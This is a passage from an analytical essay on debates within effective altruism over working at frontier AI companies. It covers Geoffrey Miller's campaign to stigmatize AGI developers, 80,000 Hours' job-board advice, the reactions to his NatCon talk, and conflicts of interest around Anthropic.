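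OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team is good evidence for the claim about influence. But 80,000 Hours credits Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy with prompting similar policies at OpenAI and DeepMind. That is real influence, though over written policies, which are easier to change than how fast companies build their models. The commenter JackM argued that a small chance of changing OpenAI could still be worth more than a good chance of success elsewhere. Raemon thought perhaps one EA in two hundred had the skill to make joining OpenAI worth considering, and doubted that such people found their jobs on a public job board.

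Miller's criticism fits 80,000 Hours' older advice better than its newer advice. In May 2024, its article *Should you work at a leading AI company?* still listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance as an advantage. In August, 80,000 Hours removed that advantage and advised readers that influencing a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job, though it could be a bonus. It also moved the risk of contributing to harmful AI to the top of the disadvantages, as one commenter on Raemon's post had asked.

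Barnes's defence of security jobs does not depend on influence, because even a reckless OpenAI would not want competitors to steal its models, and the world is safer if they can't. Someone who thinks OpenAI should close still has reason to want its models kept secure until it does. Security also protects the company's commercial advantage, so Miller's objection still applies to this work, but he never explained why its benefits would be illusory. Raemon, who thought OpenAI should find its own security staff, conceded that listing these jobs was a reasonable position.

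Nobody in these threads measured how much legitimacy the labs gain from EA. Barnes and another commenter, Jeff Kaufman, distinguished between endorsing a role and endorsing an organisation. The distinction is sound, but the board advertised its jobs in its slogan as "handpicked" to help readers tackle the world's most pressing problems, and many people will apply some of that praise to the employer. One commenter suggested surveying readers, and was prepared to accept the current approach if fewer than about 10% saw a listing as a partial endorsement of the company.

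In the AI in Context thread, a commenter named Jason treated this as a question of honesty. He thought that if 80,000 Hours advertised a job it believed was harmful because a careful person would do less harm in it than someone else, it would have to make this very clear to applicants, and he doubted that a public job board could do so. He compared advertising such a job to deploring prisons but advertising prison work as a way to advance social justice. Barnes replied that 80,000 Hours would not post a job it considered harmful in the hope that an applicant would do less harm, because that was "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger". He said it also would not post a job that a person would have to do badly to do good.

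This reply answers Jason, but it also means 80,000 Hours must be able to tell which safety jobs are real. Barnes allowed one exception, for jobs where an average recruit would do harm but a typical user of the job board would do good, but could not immediately think of an example.

Another participant in the 2024 thread, Elizabeth, asked who would learn of OpenAI's safety jobs only from 80,000 Hours. She argued that anyone qualified for them would already know of OpenAI, so the listing would mainly reassure people who were undecided. Kaufman agreed, saying he was not convinced the listing would change anybody's plans for the better. Elizabeth made an exception for security jobs, since a security specialist might never have thought of applying to OpenAI. If she is right, the board does the most good by listing security jobs, where Barnes's case is strongest, and a listing for an alignment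 researcher at a famous company adds little beyond approval.

It is harder to say how much the listings weaken stigma. Raemon accepted that EA had no real bargaining power over OpenAI and that the company would hardly notice if its jobs disappeared from the board. The effect on EAs could be larger, as they are the people Miller most needs to persuade, but 80,000 Hours already advises them against most jobs at frontier companies. A stigma could target capabilities work and spare security staff if the public could tell the two apart, but Miller deliberately proposes a blunt stigma that does not distinguish between them.

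### Would someone else take the job?

JackM mainly argued that removing the advertisement achieves nothing, because if OpenAI does not hire an EA it will hire somebody else, who will probably care less about safety. 80,000 Hours itself rejects this replaceability argument as an excuse for harmful work. It says that a person who gets an offer is probably better at the job than the next candidate, and that high salaries suggest the companies are short of talent. It adds that people have a strong common-sense reason not to do harmful work themselves, even if someone else would do it.

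An example with invented numbers shows what the argument omits. Suppose an EA applicant to a lab's safety team would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 units, and the person the lab would otherwise hire would reduce it by 7. The applicant's contribution is then 3 units. Now suppose EA's visible approval persuades an able engineer, who would otherwise have stayed away, to join the lab's capabilities team and add 5 units of risk. Risk rises by 2 units overall, even though the applicant did the safety job better than the other candidate would have. If the chance of attracting that engineer is only 20%, the expected added risk is 1 unit, and risk falls by 2 units overall. The two effects balance at a chance of 60%.

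Replaceability cuts the applicant's contribution from 10 units to 3, but it does not reduce the harm from the endorsement, because a replacement from outside EA would not bring EA's approval. JackM could fairly reply that the engineer is replaceable too, which would make the 5 units smaller. That reply is weaker if 80,000 Hours is right that the labs are short of talent.

JackM also thought that stopping AI would mean giving up enormous benefits, including help with global health and animal welfare. When Miller called these benefits speculative, JackM pointed to the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for DeepMind's work on protein folding. That work shows that AI can be very useful, but it was done by a specialised system, and the world could keep such systems while refusing to build ASI. Miller also does not need to deny the benefits, because if the risk of extinction is as high as he believes, they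 would be worth waiting for.

### If alignment is only uncertain

Miller's last premise matters most because, if it is true, even a sincere and talented safety researcher would be useless. He told Barnes that he had never seen a serious thinker make a principled argument that ASI could be aligned with human values in the long term. He added that safety research at the labs increased the danger by giving people a false sense of security.

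This conclusion is too broad even if alignment is impossible. Security staff can still prevent theft, and researchers who test models for dangerous abilities can still produce the evidence that would persuade a government to stop development. Miller had also said only that nobody had convinced him alignment was possible, which does not show that it is impossible. JackM replied that the most promising proposals use advanced AI to help oversee and align its successors, but admitted not knowing how likely they were to work.

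If alignment is merely uncertain, the inference fails. Research with a modest chance of success can be well worth doing when the stakes are this high, though its value must be weighed against any speed or respectability it gives the company. Uncertainty is an excellent reason not to build ASI yet, but it is also a reason to do more alignment research. Miller's own comment of March 2025 implies this. He wrote that there might be no safe way to develop AGI for centuries, until people understood alignment much better, and somebody has to do the research that produces that understanding.

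Miller could reply that researchers should do this work somewhere else, which is a stronger position than calling the research a sham. 80,000 Hours partly agrees, since it suggests government institutes, universities and non-profit research groups as alternatives. It also points out that researchers inside a frontier company may have better models, more computing power and more information. The choice then depends on whether these advantages outweigh the legitimacy that the researcher lends the company, and no longer on whether alignment is possible.

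### The advice in late 2026

80,000 Hours still summed up its view of frontier AI companies as "it's complicated" in September 2026, and still directed readers who had weighed the risks to a list of jobs at them. It recommended technical safety research, some governance work, safety policy design, and information security. It advised against research that makes models more powerful, and against jobs in business, marketing, communications, fundraising and sales, unless the applicant trusted the company enough to feel "awesome" about helping it. It also advised people who joined to keep friends outside the company and be ready to quit.

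Much of this advice would satisfy Raemon more than Miller. But 80,000 Hours has not substantially revised it since August 2024, which is a weakness because it asks readers to judge how responsible each company is.

80,000 Hours has also begun to advise people who already work at the labs. Its 2026 guide *What should you do next?*, which accompanies a video about OpenAI, addresses staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, on the grounds that they have rare influence which may soon disappear. One of its examples is a group of OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities and won clarifications and commitments from it. The other two, Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo, are people who left. Leung is now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the forecast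 *AI 2027*.

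## Campaigning beyond EA, 2025 to 2026

In September 2025 Miller made his argument at the National Conservatism conference (NatCon) in Washington, a gathering of politicians, writers and clergy from the American nationalist right. About 1,200 people had registered, including many Trump administration staff. Miller, who had called himself a libertarian centrist on the EA Forum a year earlier, told the audience he was a conservative, a patriot and a parent.

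Miller began his fifteen-minute talk, "Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything", by putting the chance that ASI would wipe out humanity at well over 50%. But he had found that this risk doesn't move many people, so he spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived. He said AI tutors would teach children the values of Bay Area progressives. He compared ASIs to immigrants who never assimilate and can copy themselves by the million, and said they would take every job, leaving families on welfare that AI companies might stop paying for. Artificial companions would spoil the young for marriage, and the AI industry would worship its creation as a "sand-god". He wanted a worldwide shutdown of ASI development, backed by treaties and a campaign to ostracise developers as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith".

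Miller also answered people who fear that China will build ASI if America doesn't. He said the two countries were racing off a cliff, and that once both realised it, neither would be tempted to cheat on a ban. That follows only if both governments think disaster is very likely. Miller compared ASI to Russian roulette and said experts were arguing over whether the revolver held one bullet or five. With five bullets in six chambers, a government would take the gamble only if it valued winning more than five times as much as avoiding extinction. With one bullet, it would need to value winning only more than a fifth as much. Extinction should still put off most leaders, but a government that believes the risk is lower has a reason to cheat, so a ban would need inspectors.

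### How EA and LessWrong received the talk

Miller posted the text on both forums as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025). He told EA readers that people in AI safety mostly leaned left and were ignoring possible allies while Republicans controlled the White House and Congress. The EA Forum version received 93 points, his highest score there since his 2023 essay on a moral backlash.

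One commenter sceptical about extinction from AI was glad Miller had given the talk but disputed his claim that people who know more about AI are more afraid of it. Miller narrowed this to people who know more about AI *risk*. The commenter replied that people who are already worried may read more about it, and Miller had no data to rule that out.

A reader named David asked whether Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, really opposed atheism and transhumanism, the project of improving or surpassing human nature through technology. If Miller didn't, David thought it was disrespectful and manipulative of him to talk to conservatives as though he shared their fears. Miller said he was now an agnostic, after decades as an atheist, and approved of modest genetic selection. He objected to transhumanists who want machines to replace humanity, and to atheists in AI safety whose contempt for religion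 makes them useless at reaching believers. These views are coherent, but they aren't quite what his audience heard, because he had called AI developers apostates to "our faith" as if he were a believer. Miller met the same complaint after he spoke of a prayer for AI developers in an interview for *War Room*, the programme of Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. He answered that even an atheist may pray when facing extinction.

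The reception on LessWrong was rougher. Kaj Sotala, a long-standing member, had expected to strongly upvote a post about finding common ground with conservatives, but he said the talk demonised anyone associated with building AI, including much of the AI safety community. He thought liberals who heard that AI was a left-wing project might decide to support it. He also denied that the big AI companies want people to form their closest relationships with chatbots, noting that most of them train their models to refuse sexual role-play. When another reader mentioned Mark Zuckerberg's plans for AI companions, Sotala accepted that the description partly fitted Meta as well as xAI.

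Miller said he was only choosing arguments to suit his listeners, and that he would talk to liberals about inequality. Sotala did not object to this, which is ordinary persuasion. But Miller had also told his audience that the administration was letting "our political enemies" build ASI, which is hard to reconcile with his stated wish to keep the issue non-partisan.

The commenter dr_s doubted that the alliance would last. They thought the movement around Trump was more loyal to him than to any principle, and that much of its hostility to AI would disappear if he told his supporters to like AI or if chatbots became more conservative. Others replied that allies only need to agree on stopping AGI.

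### Whether to call developers evil

Earlier in 2025, Miller had urged LessWrong readers to stigmatize people in the AGI industry. He was commenting on an essay by Nate Soares, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had urged people worried about AI to state their fears more bravely. Miller wanted them to be equally brave in condemning people. He argued that humans direct moral judgments at individuals, and that nobody will believe a parent who says a company threatens their children but won't denounce those who work there. He included the companies' safety staff. After months of shame and ostracism, he wrote, they should be able to regain acceptance by leaving and telling the public what they had seen.

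Several of those who objected were themselves critical of the industry. One commenter was willing to call both the work and Sam Altman evil, but thought that calling every researcher evil would prevent gradual changes of mind. Another, Ben, had protested outside AI companies and believed that most of their employees were contributing to the worst atrocity in history. He still distinguished people who do evil from people who are evil, and was afraid of ostracising someone by mistake. A third thought the word "evil" would make everyone reason worse.

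Miller replied that the two sides had been talking for a decade while the companies sped up, and that critics should polarise while they still had some leverage. He said executives were paying people enough to ignore their consciences, which made the guilt individual. Yet his plan depends on Ben's distinction, because a researcher can redeem himself by resigning only if the evil was in the job rather than in him.

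The thread gave some support to the fear that such language ruins discussion. Commenters trying to define evil were soon arguing about Adolf Eichmann. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, called the Nazi comparisons abhorrent and said the tactic made him not want to talk to the people using it. Miller had not brought up Eichmann, and one researcher's reaction can't show how thousands would react. Still, the stigma was meant to drive people like Barak away from OpenAI, and it alienated him from the critics instead.

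Knight, another commenter, compared Miller's plan with militant veganism. He argued that calling meat-eaters murderers might work where nearly everyone is vegetarian, but that a small movement loses credibility by doing so. Someone else pointed out that the comparison is weak because most people eat meat but hardly anyone builds ASI, so the public can condemn developers without condemning itself. Miller cited the campaigns against slavery, landmines and chemical weapons. Knight came to think the idea deserved more attention, but he would still have targeted chief executives rather than researchers.

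Miller narrowed his position on whom to stigmatize. Under the NatCon post, he had called for stigmatizing "anyone associated" with building AGI or ASI. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, supported a stigma on frontier developers but not on people who make self-driving cars or are trying to stop ASI. Miller largely agreed, and said he had no problem with narrow AI. He is chief science adviser to Keeper, a company with an AI matchmaking app, an interest he had disclosed at NatCon. The exemption makes his proposal fairer, but it is hard to reconcile with his 2023 forecast that anger at narrow AI would start the backlash.

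A commenter named Matrice thought ostracism would fail because developers mostly mix with other developers and like-minded optimists. Matrice proposed boycotts instead, since far more people use Google and Microsoft products than know anyone who builds AGI. Miller doubted that hundreds of millions of people would give up Gmail or Windows, but conceded that boycotts might help. Matrice replied that they were discussing a world in which most people already expected ASI to kill them, and that such people could surely organise to switch email providers.

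Matrice had the stronger argument about the general public. Miller had a point about EA and the circles around LessWrong, where many people have friends and housemates who develop AI and, he complained, kept quiet for that reason. But those people are also the most likely to have heard the arguments already.

### Anthropic and the promise of cures

Miller next criticized Anthropic, the company that EAs had trusted most. Mikhail Samin had published a long article accusing Anthropic of quietly weakening its responsible scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models improve. Samin said the company had, among other things, dropped a commitment to plan for pauses and loosened its protections against theft by insiders. He wanted Anthropic's staff to reconsider working on capabilities or to demand much stronger governance.

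In a LessWrong comment, Miller called the article one of the most persuasive he had read on the site. He wrote that EAs had been "fooled twice", supporting first OpenAI and then Anthropic, and that 80,000 Hours had sent people to both. He thought they should have foreseen this because almost anyone would betray a principle for billions of dollars. He now called Anthropic "shamelessly evil".

This argument is more troubling for EA than Miller's attacks on Altman's character, because if nearly anyone would give in, the movement can't protect itself by finding better founders. But it also weakens the case for shaming. Someone who would abandon his principles for $10 billion can presumably bear some unpopularity, so stigma would have to work on junior staff, who have far less to gain. Miller also went beyond Samin's evidence when he wrote that Anthropic had violated *most* of its safety commitments.

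In March 2026, Miller disputed the AI industry's promise of medical cures in *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases*. He argued that companies trained language models on billions of examples of human writing, but no comparable record exists of what happens inside human bodies. He added that developers can judge a paragraph in seconds, while the side effects of a treatment for ageing may take decades to appear. He thought the money going into ASI would do far more for longevity if it were spent on longevity research.

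One commenter imagined an ASI running trillions of experiments on tissue in tiny laboratories, testing treatments on short-lived animals, and eventually simulating biology from atoms up. Miller found this wildly speculative and predicted that the first few thousand patients given cancer-killing nanobots would die horribly. Another commenter, Dylan, thought such experiments might take an ASI a decade at most, and that China would collect the medical data that Americans refused to hand over. A third fully agreed with Miller and complained that people assume a machine that wins mathematics competitions will soon cure death.

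Miller argued convincingly that cures would be slow, but he gave no reason to think that ASI wouldn't speed them up. If the physical world slows a superintelligence trying to cure people, it may also slow one trying to kill them, which would weaken his warnings about ASI, though killing takes much less knowledge of the body. The following month, the physician Emilia Javorsky made a case similar to Miller's about cures in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer* (2026), a podcast episode about how the promise of a cure makes any delay look like letting people die.

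### When the stigma fell on EA

By 2026 Miller belonged to Humans First, a group that campaigns for AI safety among conservatives. David Sacks, the Trump administration's adviser on AI, called it a front for effective altruists. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* made the same charge, that EA money had built a fake grassroots movement to win conservatives over to rules that EA's own institutions would write and enforce. Miller said that he was an effective altruist, a conservative and a member of Humans First, and that the story angered him.

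Attacks on EA grew in September. In *Geoffrey Miller's Quick takes*, Miller told the EA Forum that Trump, Sacks and the Department of War were running a coordinated campaign under the motto "Americanism, not Effective Altruism". He called it the worst public relations crisis in EA's history and asked why the movement's leaders were silent. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, likened EA's "doomsayers" to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026). Miller had confronted Sankar from the audience at NatCon a year earlier, telling him that the AI industry had almost nothing in common with national conservatism.

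Forum readers disagreed about how much this mattered. One showed that far fewer people had looked up EA on Wikipedia than after FTX collapsed, but Miller doubted that angry partisans check Wikipedia. Some wanted to ignore Trump until he lost interest, while others thought EA should spend more on communications. A media manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism said her team was taking the matter seriously. When one reader described Trump's movement as the antithesis of EA, Miller called this outrageously partisan and recommended a book on conservatism. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that critics saw the attacks as a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

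Miller had long argued that stigma could change an industry's standing quickly, without waiting for laws. His account of September supports this. Within weeks, he reported, thousands of influential people who had never heard of EA were calling it a degenerate cult. His account also illustrates the danger his critics had warned of, because the campaign did not distinguish between EAs who work at Anthropic and EAs who want to close it, and Miller, who wants to close it, was caught up in it too. His report of how readily influencers followed the president partly bears out dr_s's prediction, but one forum reader noted that Republicans as a whole had not yet turned against AI safety.

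### Other positions in EA's dispute

Holly Elmore, the pause campaigner, also argues that nobody should work for the labs, but she emphasises how the jobs change people. A forum commenter drew from her argument the hypotheses that people underestimate how much money and prestige shape their beliefs, and that they overestimate how much they influence their colleagues relative to how much their colleagues influence them. The commenter suggested that anyone who joins a lab should live on much less than their salary, keep friends outside the lab and announce in advance what would make them leave. Another reader thought Elmore's advice was overstated and probably harmful. Her explanation is more useful than Miller's talk of selling souls, because it also covers people who never notice that they have changed.

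William MacAskill, whose textbook Miller once assigned, wants EA to go in nearly the opposite direction. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he argued that EA should work on making the transition to a post-AGI society go well, rather than fade away or return to global health and animal welfare. This work would include neglected problems such as the welfare and character of AI systems and the concentration of power among a few people. Miller had already called a similar goal at 80,000 Hours naive. The two disagree about whether people can still stop AGI and about where EAs should work. MacAskill has since argued that the character of AI models matters enormously and that a handful of people inside the AI companies decide it. If he is right, EAs who refuse to work at those companies leave these decisions to others.

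In November, Connor Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. He wanted humanists to take the lead instead. Miller had made both accusations, but in September he was still defending EA's name and wanted the movement to change sides.

Miller's direct influence is easiest to see in Remmelt, the critic of the 80,000 Hours job board, who shared press excerpts from the NatCon talk on both forums. Others seem to have reached similar views independently. Elmore starts from the psychology of employment and Samin from Anthropic's policies. The forum post *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* traces how the company moved from cautious research to selling models to Amazon and the military while EA continued to support it. This agreement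 counts for more than citations of Miller would, because his rhetoric can't explain it.

### Influence from the inside

Samin's article is also relevant to whether EAs can influence a lab from the inside. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy had been one of the better examples of this. If the company quietly weakened the policy, as Samin says, that influence did not hold up well.

In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee described a different obstacle, an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched research papers for anything unflattering. He said researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. He spoke anonymously and only about OpenAI, but if his account is typical, the public sees too little of the work that might justify having safety staff at a lab.

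EA's financial interest in Anthropic complicates any campaign to stigmatize the company. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), Émile Torres, a fierce opponent who calls EA a cult, predicted that Anthropic's share offering would bring the movement billions of dollars. Torres overstates the connection by calling Anthropic "basically an EA organization", but the conflict of interest is real. If donors hold $1 billion in Anthropic shares and a successful campaign halves the share price, the causes they support could lose up to $500 million. In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis argued that effective altruists increasingly fund one another. If so, the people deciding whether to condemn Anthropic may also depend on its success for their salaries. The same money could pay for safety research outside the labs,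 or even for campaigns to pause AI, but Miller has good reason to doubt that a movement will work hard to make its own donors poorer.

One employee, Jacob Coxon, did give up such money. The 27-year-old, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, two months before his shares vested, and warned in a post that the labs were gambling with human survival. More than a hundred million people read the post within a day. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, objected that Coxon had feared AGI long before he took either job, and that he had timed his exit with help from an EA network.

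If the AI researcher Ben Goertzel is right about that history, Coxon is a mixed example for Miller. Coxon's fears did not stop him from helping two companies build more powerful models, which is what Miller says happens to EAs who join AI companies. But he then did what Miller's plea had asked of developers, and the public listened largely because he had worked at those companies.
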